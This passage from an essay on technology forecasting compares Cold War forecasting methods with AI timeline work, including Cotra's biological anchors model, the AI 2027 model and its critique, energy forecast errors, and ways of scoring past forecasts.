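The older field still publishes separately from AI forecasting. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that used trend extrapolation. Searches for the review returned 5,498 articles from 1990 to 2022, of which 25 met its criteria. The paper also compares 14 earlier reviews of technology forecasting, none from an AI forecasting group.

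Vocabulary may be part of the reason. In one of their searches, Tsai and colleagues looked for titles containing forms of both "technology" and "forecast." None of the four AI works with complete lists has either word in its title. An AI researcher searching for "scaling" or "benchmarks" would be just as unlikely to find Martino.

### Well-known methods that nobody cites

Robert Merton, an American sociologist of science, observed that once everyone in a field knows an idea, writers use it without naming its source, and newcomers may never learn that it had one. He called this "obliteration by incorporation." For example, physicists use Newton's laws without citing Newton, and readers do not conclude that those physicists rediscovered the laws.

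Kwa et al. and Sevilla et al. both calculate their error ranges with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the method in 1979, but neither paper's reference list includes him. Both groups clearly inherited it from him, probably through courses and software, and left him out because the method is so well known among people who analyze data.

Item response theory, the branch of psychological testing behind METR's time horizon and Epoch's capability scale, is a milder case. Its founders, including Frederic Lord and Georg Rasch, worked in the 1950s and 1960s. Kwa and colleagues credit the theory but cite an introduction from 2001 and a handbook from 2017. Ho and colleagues cite a web page from Columbia University's school of public health. Merton also noticed this pattern of crediting whoever passed an idea on most recently. The older field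 did the same when the National Research Council credited Martino with a definition he had taken from Lenz.

So how much does a missing citation show? An author who has never heard of a work can't cite it. Let q be the probability that an author who does know the work leaves it out anyway. A missing citation then changes the odds that the author did not know it as follows:

new odds = old odds × 1/q

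The table starts from even odds. The last column assumes that either all four authors knew the work or none did, and that if they knew it, each decided independently whether to cite it.

| Chance that an informed author omits the work (q) | Probability of ignorance after one missing citation | After four |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 60% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |
| 10% | 91% | 99.99% |

For fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale, q is probably 90% or more because almost nobody cites a source for that, so a missing reference to Lenz is close to worthless as evidence. For a questionnaire labeled a Delphi study, q is much lower, because researchers who use the name usually cite RAND or a later guide.

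Merton's explanation also works better for methods than for experience. People can learn to fit a trend line without learning which past trend lines failed, and an author discussing those failures would normally need to cite a source. Kwa and colleagues warn that the growth of the time horizon may change for reasons specific to AI, such as slower growth in compute and the automation of AI research. None of their 52 references is a study of how trend forecasts for other technologies turned out. This is better evidence of a gap than the absence of citations to Lenz, although they may have known such studies and thought them irrelevant.

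### How the old methods could have arrived indirectly

If AI forecasters inherited methods from the older field without citing it, the methods must have reached them by some indirect route. The best-documented route for trend lines begins with Moore, whom Sevilla and colleagues cite when they compare the growth of training compute before 2010 with Moore's law. But Moore did not pass on the Air Force's methods. He published his extrapolation in a trade magazine in 1965, before the main textbooks of technological forecasting existed, and gave no references. Citing Moore therefore connects AI forecasters to the Cold War chip industry, and only loosely to the forecasting discipline that developed at the same time.

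AI has its own early example of trend extrapolation. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, published in 1995, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the trend, correctly predicting that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The book became the standard introduction to AI, so many researchers could have seen the method there without reading anything on forecasting.

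Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, are also plausible intermediaries. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec charted how much computing power a fixed sum could buy over the twentieth century and compared it with an estimate for the human brain. Kurzweil later traced the growth of computing through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He argued that each follows an S-curve and that a new one takes over as the old one levels off. This pattern is an envelope curve, though Kurzweil did not call it one, and his popular books brought the idea to far more readers than Ayres had reached.

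The reference lists offer little support for this route. None of the four complete lists includes Moravec or Kurzweil. Kwa and colleagues cite Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the computing power of the brain, which discusses Moravec's estimates, and Cotra's report, which builds on Carlsmith's. But Moravec's contribution to that line of work was the comparison between computers and brains, which is separate from the trend curve. Connecting Kurzweil to the Cold War forecasters would still require evidence that he took the pattern from Ayres or a similar forecaster.

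AI forecasters draw on older work on expert judgment mainly through Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments are the model for much of the Forecasting Research Institute's work. His research also has Cold War origins. In 1984 he joined a National Research Council committee on preventing nuclear war, where he heard experts disagree about the Soviet Union with no way to tell who was right. He began asking experts for probability forecasts and scoring them. RAND's long-range panels did not score their forecasts, so Tetlock must have found the practice elsewhere. Weather forecasters had been scoring probabilities since 1950. Repeated rounds and the exchange of reasons could have come from Delphi, Tetlock's own experiments or both. The persuasion tournament's reference list is the obvious place to look for an answer, but it has not been checked.

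AI surveys have the most direct personal links to the older field. Grace cites Gruetzemacher's survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) thanks them both for feedback. So at least one expert on Delphi was advising people who ran AI surveys. They may have chosen a single round of questions because it suited thousands of busy respondents, not because they were unaware of Delphi's repeated rounds.

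### The case that any sensible forecaster would do the same

AI forecasters may have arrived at methods resembling the older field's without borrowing them. Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries by one person alone are the ones that need explaining. Forecasters will try a logarithmic scale when their measurements grow by a steady percentage, and will ask experts when they have no measurements. Moore drew his line without a forecasting textbook, and presumably anyone at OpenAI or METR could do the same.

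Three of the four complete lists support this view, because the papers credit other disciplines. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* compares its formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. The paper expresses hope for a deeper theory that would explain the formulas, as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics. The time horizon and the capability scale both come from psychological testing. Epoch's scale resembles the composite measures that engineers proposed in the 1970s and 1980s, but Epoch credits the idea to psychological testing, not to engineering.

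The two fields also share few of the arbitrary details that would be evidence of copying. RAND took a single date from each expert, whereas Grace and colleagues average whole curves. The persuasion tournament had four stages and RAND had four questionnaires, but four is such a small number that the match could easily be a coincidence.

One weakness of the argument from common sense is that methods look more obvious once they are familiar. Engineers had logarithmic paper long before 1945, yet von Kármán's group relied on expert opinion, and in 1959 Lenz thought explicit methods needed a thesis to defend them. By 2018 the chip industry had spent half a century planning around a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and people in computing didn't need to be persuaded to extrapolate such trends. Cold War forecasting may have influenced AI forecasting mainly by making its methods seem natural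 to people who never read its textbooks.

The scaling laws, the time horizon and the capability scale probably arose independently of the older field, because their authors credit other sources. The compute trend owes something to Moore, whom its authors cite. There is too little evidence to decide whether the expert panels arose independently. Most of the people involved are still working, so the simplest test would be to ask them when they first heard of Delphi or Ralph Lenz.

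## Core assumptions in models of AI timelines

In *Forecasting* (1978), William Ascher studied why expert forecasts fail by comparing fifty years of forecasts of American population, economic growth, energy use, transportation and technology with what had happened. He concluded that accuracy depended mainly on core assumptions, the forecaster's beliefs about what drives a trend. A method only works out what those beliefs imply, so a simple method is usually enough when they are sound, and a sophisticated one can't make up for wrong ones.

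Two of the most influential models of AI timelines are the one in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report and the one behind *AI 2027*.

### Ascher's evidence and the energy forecasts

Ascher also found that forecasters kept using core assumptions after they were out of date, which he called assumption drag. American population forecasts are a clear example. Birth rates had fallen for decades by the 1930s, and demographers assumed they would stay low. In 1947, with the postwar baby boom under way, a government projection still showed the population peaking at about 165 million around 1990. The actual population passed that figure in 1955. The demographers' method was good, since it followed each age group separately through births and deaths, but they had to assume the future birth rate.

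Assumption drag, the continued use of outdated assumptions, occurs because specialists wait to see whether a change will last, and because a large model costs so much to rebuild that people keep using the old one. A recent forecast made with a simple method can therefore be a better guide than an older, more elaborate one.

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules.

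| Forecast | Method | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends and engineering judgment | 141 | 37% |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | Trend extrapolation | 201 | 95% |
| Dupree, 1975 | The same, revised after the oil embargo | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Econometric model | 168 | 63% |

Dupree and West's forecast depends almost entirely on one number. Energy use was about 75 exajoules in 1972, and they expected it to grow by 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades:

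75 × 1.036^28 ≈ 202

With growth of 1.15% a year, the same calculation gives 103. The higher rate came from assuming that energy use would keep rising in step with the economy. It stopped doing so after the 1973 embargo, when Americans began to use energy more efficiently. Dupree's revision two years later removed only 30% of the eventual error.

Hudson and Jorgenson had a much more complex model, four more years of data and roughly the right energy prices, yet their forecast was only slightly better than Dupree's. Later researchers could make models of this type produce the right total only by entering prices several times higher than the real ones. The models had no good way to represent new technology that saves energy.

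Craig and colleagues also describe how Will Keepin, a visiting researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, took some of the input assumptions from a multimillion-dollar energy study and reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator. The 1963 study was about right for 1980 only because it had forecast too little growth before the embargo and too much afterward, and these errors offset each other.

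One qualification to Ascher's conclusion is that a method can lead a forecaster to notice a bad assumption. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission added up electricity use appliance by appliance. It found that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so it correctly predicted that demand would grow more slowly. A forecaster extrapolating total electricity use would have had no reason to check how many households had air conditioning.

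Some utilities still overestimated demand after the embargo. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues found that most of twelve electric utilities in the western United States did so in forecasts from the mid-2000s, largely because they assumed too much economic growth.

### Growth analogy and precursor trends

Before there were models of AI timelines, one way technological forecasters made predictions was by growth analogy. They assumed that a technology would develop as a living thing grows, and the S-curve came from this comparison. Hetman thought it a useful reminder that development has stages, but considered some of the biological analogies far-fetched. These analogies wrongly implied that an internal law governs each technology's growth, when growth also depends on how much people decide to spend, which can change.

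The other method uses one trend as a precursor of another, as Lenz did with combat and transport aircraft. The forecast can extend only as far ahead as the lag between the two. According to Hetman, the main difficulty is measuring the lag, since the leading and following devices rarely have exactly the same performance. The method also requires the two technologies to stay a fairly constant distance apart, or to share a cause.

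This stopped being true for aircraft. Fighters reached twice the speed of sound in the late 1950s, and Concorde carried passengers at about that speed from 1976. But Concorde was expensive to run, and since it retired in 2003 airliners have all flown below the speed of sound. Airlines had wanted speed for a different reason than air forces, and their reason turned out to be weaker.

### How the biological anchors model works

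Cotra's report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, combines a biological analogy with a precursor trend. The analogy supplies a quantity, the amount of computation behind human intelligence, rather than the shape of a growth curve. The precursor trend is the growth of affordable compute. The report forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

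The calculation starts with the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that about 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. A person of about thirty has lived for 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Cotra's lowest estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI is only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Her highest, about 10^41 operations, assumes that developers would have to repeat evolution's search, and it estimates the computation in all the nervous systems that have existed since animals first evolved them.

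Between these extremes are three anchors that assume a neural network about as large as the brain and ask how much training it would need. Cotra used this relationship:

training compute = operations per second × length of each lesson × number of lessons

A lesson's length is the time a model must act before it can learn whether it did well. In round numbers close to Cotra's, a network might use 10^16 operations per second and need 10^15 lessons. Training it would take 10^31 operations if each lesson lasted one second, and 10^36 if each lasted about a day (10^5 seconds). Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra divided the probability among several lengths.

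| Anchor | Probability |
|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, lessons of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, lessons of up to several days | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, lessons of weeks to years | 15% |
| Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| All of animal evolution | 10% |
| None of these; the requirement is higher | 10% |

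These weights produce a spread of possible requirements, all based on the algorithms of 2020. The rest of the model estimates what a developer could afford:

effective compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent × savings from better algorithms

Cotra assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it equaled 1% of US GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed to train transformative AI every two to three years, up to a limit. For each year, the chance that transformative AI is affordable equals the share of the possible compute requirements that a developer could meet by then. This chance reached 50% in about 2052.

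The precursor part of this argument is weaker than Lenz's because it has no measured lag behind it. Lenz could measure how long transport aircraft took to match combat aircraft at a series of speeds. Cotra had no earlier case in which a machine had reached an animal's level of computation and then, a known time later, its level of ability. The model in effect assumes that this lag is zero once developers can afford enough computation.

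### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, criticized the method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Similarly, knowing that the brain runs on about 20 watts doesn't help predict when AI will arrive. He noted that Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected machines with human-level computing power by about 2010. Yudkowsky also argued that the compute requirement depends on how well people understand intelligence, which changes as they discover new methods. He expected such discoveries to bring advanced AI sooner than the report suggested.

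Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was most useful for setting rough bounds. If developers could eventually build transformative AI by brute force, there was reason not to expect it much later than the date they could afford to do so, and better ideas could bring it sooner. This is a fair defense of the framework, but many readers took 2052 as a best guess, which is how Cotra had presented it.

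Yudkowsky was right that the date in Cotra's report was too late and that its treatment of progress in methods was its weak point. He gave less credit to what the report got right. Developers have since made most of their progress with large neural networks and rapidly growing budgets, much as Cotra assumed, and without a new theory of intelligence.

### Which input was wrong

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040, mainly because she now thought that AI able to automate programming and AI research would be enough, and that developers could train it on short tasks. In a published discussion in November 2023, she gave a median of about 2036 for AI able to do nearly all remote jobs.

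Cotra's forecast of raw compute has held up well. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so her assumptions imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10^26.

Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress was much less accurate. When she wrote the report, OpenAI researchers had found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy was halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can improve faster on a test they measure constantly than on a distant goal that nobody can test. In 2025, Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that algorithmic progress cut compute requirements sixfold each year, equivalent to halving them in less than five months. In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger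 Scott Alexander also found most of the report's premises impressively accurate and attributed most of the forecast's error to this one.

A simple version of the model shows how much it matters. This version uses Cotra's figures for hardware and spending, starts from 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and replaces the spread of requirements with a single number. The middle column is near the center of Cotra's range.

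| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | Requirement of 10^32 | Requirement of 10^35 | Requirement of 10^38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2038 | 2048 | 2061 |
| 16 months | 2033 | 2039 | 2046 |
| Under 5 months (sixfold a year) | 2026 | 2029 | 2032 |

With slow algorithmic progress, this version gives a date close to Cotra's. The 16-month rate available in 2020 would have made the date nine years earlier.

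The table also shows that the importance of Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve slowly, the choice of anchor is crucial, because compute requirements that differ by a factor of a million give dates 23 years apart. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold each year, the dates are only six years apart. A judgment about the pace of research influenced the date more than the comparison with the brain did, although that comparison took up much of Cotra's report and most of the argument about it.

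The bottom row isn't a forecast, because it leaves out Cotra's limit on the total saving. Reaching 10^35 in 2029 would require algorithms more than ten million times as efficient as those of 2020. Ho and colleagues measured savings only for abilities that models already had, and their range was very wide. Nobody knows whether the same rate applies to abilities that no model has yet.

### How the AI 2027 model extends the time horizon

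The AI Futures Project's April 2025 timeline model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The forecast doesn't rely on comparisons with the human brain. One version of the model extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon. A second estimates when AI will reach the top of a benchmark of research tasks, then adds time for each ability the benchmark doesn't test, such as working with very large bodies of code.

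The first version starts from the length of task that the best model completed 80% of the time in early 2025, about 15 minutes. The forecaster then chooses the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, the current doubling time, and the shape of the curve. One author put the required horizon at about six weeks of work and another at ten years. The authors gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

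Finally, the model speeds up progress as AI begins to help with AI research. Suppose that half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from compute, and that AI makes research on algorithms five times faster. Overall progress is then

(5 + 1) / 2 = 3 times as fast

"AI 2027" assumes that AI research speeds up gradually, reaching a fivefold speedup by the time a superhuman coder arrives. The simulation repeats the calculation thousands of times with different inputs to produce a range of arrival dates. The most likely single year was around 2027, but the medians were generally later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 when the scenario was published.

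### titotal's critique of the curve

In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who later found the error in the LEAP survey, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

As n grows, this approaches T/r. If the first doubling takes five months and r is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value.

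The next table applies the formula from March 2025 and leaves out any speedup from AI research. The second target is 16,384 hours, about eight years of work. The last column keeps this target but starts from a horizon a thousand times shorter, under one second.

| Reduction at each doubling | 256 hours | 16,384 hours | 16,384 hours, from under one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | May 2029 | November 2031 | January 2036 |
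| 5% | July 2028 | November 2029 | May 2031 |
| 10% | December 2027 | August 2028 | February 2029 |

Making the starting model a thousand times worse delays the result by more than four years in the top row, but by six months in the bottom row. The choice of curve largely determined the date. titotal complained that the forecast appeared to rest on measurements of AI but was hardly affected by them.

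titotal also ran the model backward and found that it didn't match the horizons METR had measured for earlier models. A curve that the authors had published to illustrate the forecast was not one the model had actually produced, and the code departed from the written description in places.

Energy forecasts had a similar problem. In the 1960s Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of American energy used to generate electricity had been rising by 2.6% a year, which implied a share of 50% in 2000. Craig and colleagues note that Starr did not consider where the limit might be. At that rate, the share would have passed 100% in 2027. The forecast was already too high by 2000, when the actual share was 33%, though a formula that eventually gives an impossible answer may still be accurate for a while.

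Lifland and his co-authors accepted several of titotal's points, corrected the model and changed how they presented it. They kept the accelerating curve for two reasons. First, going from one-year to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Second, an AI that could do every task a person can, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

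These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they don't show that each doubling should be 10% shorter, and assuming 5% instead would move the date in the middle column by more than a year. Later data so far fit both constant and shrinking doubling times. A constant doubling time of 4.2 months fits the 27-fold rise in METR's best measured horizon between March 2025 and November 2026. A first doubling of five months, with each later one 10% shorter, also fits, giving a 29-fold rise. If 80% horizons grew in proportion, they reach 16,384 hours in October 2030 with the constant doubling time and in August 2028 with the shrinking one.

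METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, lies between what the two curves imply for late 2026. Another year of measurements would distinguish between the curves, if METR can find long enough tasks.

### The revised models

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the original model with one that calculates the rate of research from human programmers, AI programmers and computing power for experiments. That rate determines how quickly algorithms improve. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. The project attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. It revised the dates again in April 2026, after time horizons lengthened and coding agents became more capable.

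| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI is affordable | About 2052 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| November 2023 | Cotra | AI can do nearly all remote jobs | About 2036 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AI fully automates coding | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AI fully automates coding | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI fully automates coding | Mid-2028 |
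| April 2026 | Lifland | AI fully automates coding | Mid-2030 |

The two groups forecast different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. But within the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model in December and got dates more than two years apart. As Ascher would have expected, the difference came from the values they entered for things nobody can yet measure.

### Stated assumptions and sensitivity

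Both groups state their assumptions far better than the energy modelers did. Cotra published the probability she gave each anchor, with a spreadsheet and code that let readers enter their own numbers. The AI Futures Project released its code in 2025 and put the revised model on a website where anyone can change the inputs. Keepin had to work from outside to show that a large energy study's results mostly restated its assumptions. titotal could analyze the AI Futures Project's model in a similar way within weeks because the project had published everything needed.

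The National Research Council advises users of forecasting models to pay less attention to the specific forecast than to how it changes with different inputs and assumptions. AI timeline models have made this possible only partly. Cotra gave more cautious and more aggressive versions of her model, but none used a rate of algorithmic progress close to what Ho and colleagues later estimated. The first AI 2027 model varied its inputs thousands of times, but every simulation with superexponential growth used the same 10% reduction, so the spread of dates looked thorough but left out uncertainty about one of the most important inputs.

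Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, considers several ways to test a long-range model before its forecasts come due. One is to see whether it reproduces the past. A model can pass simply because its makers chose the inputs to fit past data, but titotal was right to treat failure as a warning. Another is to compare models, though Ascher cautions that agreement among them may mean little if forecasters share outlooks, methods and data. The two versions of the 2025 AI model gave similar dates, but the same people had chosen the inputs for both, and both relied on estimates of how much AI would speed up research.

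### Assumption drag in both directions

A forecaster who has used all the evidence should not be able to predict which way the next revision will go. If revisions keep going the same way, the forecaster is probably still using an old assumption. Dupree's energy forecast fell from 201 exajoules to 172 and was still 69 exajoules too high. Cotra moved her dates earlier twice. Two moves in the same direction could easily be chance, but her January 2026 guess about time horizons also soon looked too low.

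Forecasters who expected slower progress show a similar pattern. In the 2023 discussion, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected that AI would take about 40 years, until around 2063, to become able to do nearly all remote jobs. By the spring of 2025, his median was about 2045. Erdil had good reasons for caution, including how much human work depends on abilities nobody had tested in AI, but an 18-year change in a year and a half suggests that his first forecast rested on assumptions that were already out of date.

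Some of the delay in updating AI timelines comes from a belief that AI forecasts are always too early. Past forecasts support this belief. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and RAND's panel expected a machine to pass its IQ test by 1990. People who discounted such forecasts were usually right for half a century, so it was easy to keep discounting them after 2020, when AI began to improve faster than many specialists expected. Demographers in 1947 had similarly been right about birth rates for years before they underestimated the baby boom.

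People who rely on someone else's forecast can prolong the influence of its outdated assumptions. In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI a roughly even chance by 2060, relying partly on Cotra's report. Cotra could change her model, but other people's plans and arguments still contained the old date. This is especially likely with an elaborate report, because readers trust the work that went into it and few can tell which of its inputs are out of date.

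The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often, and in both directions. In December 2025 it moved them later after removing an overly optimistic assumption about research, and four months later it moved them earlier. Frequent revision protects against drag but risks overreacting to recent news. If progress resembles Farmer and Lafond's random walk, a forecaster who raises the expected growth rate after every impressive model will revise too much.

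Neither group's model takes much account of deliberate responses. Ascher calls this a common weakness of environmental models, many of which estimate how a problem will grow but leave out the policies it provokes. The energy forecasters likewise failed to foresee how strongly Americans would respond to expensive oil. AI timeline models mostly calculate what happens if developers go as fast as money and technology allow. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to change the forecast dates much, but an enforced limit on training could push those dates back by years. Better benchmarks and better estimates of algorithmic progress would not help a forecaster predict such a limit.

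## Checking forecasts against what happened

Ascher could score an old forecast of population or energy use by comparing it with the actual figure. A forecast of an invention is harder to score, because someone has to decide whether what it described decades ago now exists. A few researchers have tried this with old technology forecasts, and AI forecasters have begun checking their own.

### Three audits of old technology forecasts

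*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) is the best-known audit. It evaluates *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts rated each innovation on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" About 45% passed, with an average rating of "Okay" or better.

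About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, while no other field did better than about half. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that the judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation (which had two entries), mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defense. Albright's explanation is that computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable before 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to extend.

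Kott and Perconti (2018), two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a higher success rate in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields, giving 1 for true, 0 for false and fractions for partly true. A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had built and qualified the system, put it on sale, or used it even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection, so forecasts about information technology were again more accurate.

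Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) that, of nine attributes of a forecast, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate. Carie Mullins, one of the four authors, had studied the same question for the Pentagon. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that work found that trend methods predicted timing better than expert opinion did. Both findings support Lenz's case for explicit methods, though part of these methods' advantage may come from the technologies they are applied to. Forecasters can only extrapolate where someone has kept measurements, and Albright's results suggest that technologies with steady, measured trends are easier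 to forecast by any method.

Fye and colleagues found that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Kott and Perconti's figure of 76% isn't directly comparable, because the two studies counted successes differently. Suppose someone in 1990 predicted a device for 2010 and it appeared in 2000. Kott and Perconti would count a success, since the device existed by 2010. Fye and colleagues would count a failure, since they allowed an error of 30% of the predicted wait, which means the device had to appear between 2004 and 2016.

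### Why a hit rate can mislead

The judges' rules matter less when a forecast is precise. Albright's panel disagreed most about vaguely worded entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Kott and Perconti discarded the vaguest statements before scoring, which made the scoring fairer but probably made the forecasters look more accurate than they were. They also removed caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into "will be available."

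Lenient judging can also raise a hit rate, and forecasters are often the most lenient judges of their own forecasts. The blog Hinesight reports that its author, the author's colleagues and the magazine editor Ed Cornish were about 67% accurate, while Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 hits, which is 48%, or 57% if each of its 13 partial hits earns half a point. Kott and Perconti's score rises to 89% if a forecast counts as a success for pointing to a line of research that still looks promising. The National Research Council agrees that a forecast can be useful without being accurate, but that is a reason to measure usefulness separately from accuracy.

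A hit rate also depends on how easy the predictions were. In 1967 thousands of American companies already had computers, so predicting that businesses would use them widely took little foresight. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts about the same hundred innovations at the time. Without such a poll for comparison, it is unclear whether 45% is a good hit rate.

Selective memory can also make past forecasts look better than they were. In 2014 newspapers praised Isaac Asimov for an essay he had written fifty years earlier about the world of 2014, but no newspaper goes back to the many forecasts of 1964 that turned out badly. This is less of a problem for Kahn and Wiener's list because their book was famous long before anyone could check it. However, neither the audit of their list nor the audit of Kott and Perconti's collection counts important technologies that the forecasters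 failed to mention, and those omissions may be the most damaging errors for a military planner.

### Scoring probabilities with the Brier score

A hit rate doesn't account for how confident the forecaster was. Someone who gives a hundred events a 45% chance each, and sees 45 of them happen, has judged the odds perfectly. Kahn and Wiener were much more confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list, and Muehlhauser argues this meant they expected about that share of the forecasts to come true.

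The Brier score, which weather forecasters adopted in the 1950s, takes confidence into account. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A forecast of 80% therefore scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not

Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener had put 90% on every innovation and 45% had come true, they would have scored

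0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

which is much worse than answering 50% throughout. The formula also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by saying 70%, and would do worse on average by exaggerating or hedging.

Scoring a forecast requires a question with a definite answer. Before the outcome is known, someone must fix the date, the threshold and the source that will settle it. A forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" is too vague to score, but a forecast of "the highest published score on a named benchmark by June 30" can be scored. Specific questions leave the judge little room to be generous. Several people can also answer the same question, and their answers provide the baseline that Albright lacked.

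Even so, a handful of questions is too few to show who forecasts better. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% and another 60%. The better forecaster's expected lead is only 0.01 per question, but luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about nine times as much. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes more than 300 independent questions. The score also barely distinguishes between forecasts of unlikely events. If something happens after one person gave it 2% and another gave it 0.1%, their scores are 0.96 and 0.998, although the first thought it twenty times as likely.

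### Forecasts of AI benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. They gave probability distributions and earned prizes for accuracy. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results lay far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was a little faster than they expected on recognizing actions in videos, and slower on image recognition that withstands deliberate interference.

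The MATH error was as large as it was because Google happened to publish the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high. But the jump came about three years early, since the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until June 2025. Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group to predict the score for 2026, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast.

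Some forecasters did better in the next round. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that he had entered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, where a well-calibrated forecaster would expect many results to fall. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. His paid forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU result.

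In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) found that the crowd had only narrowly beaten chance on these. The crowd did not do clearly worse on questions due in about two years than on those due in under a year.

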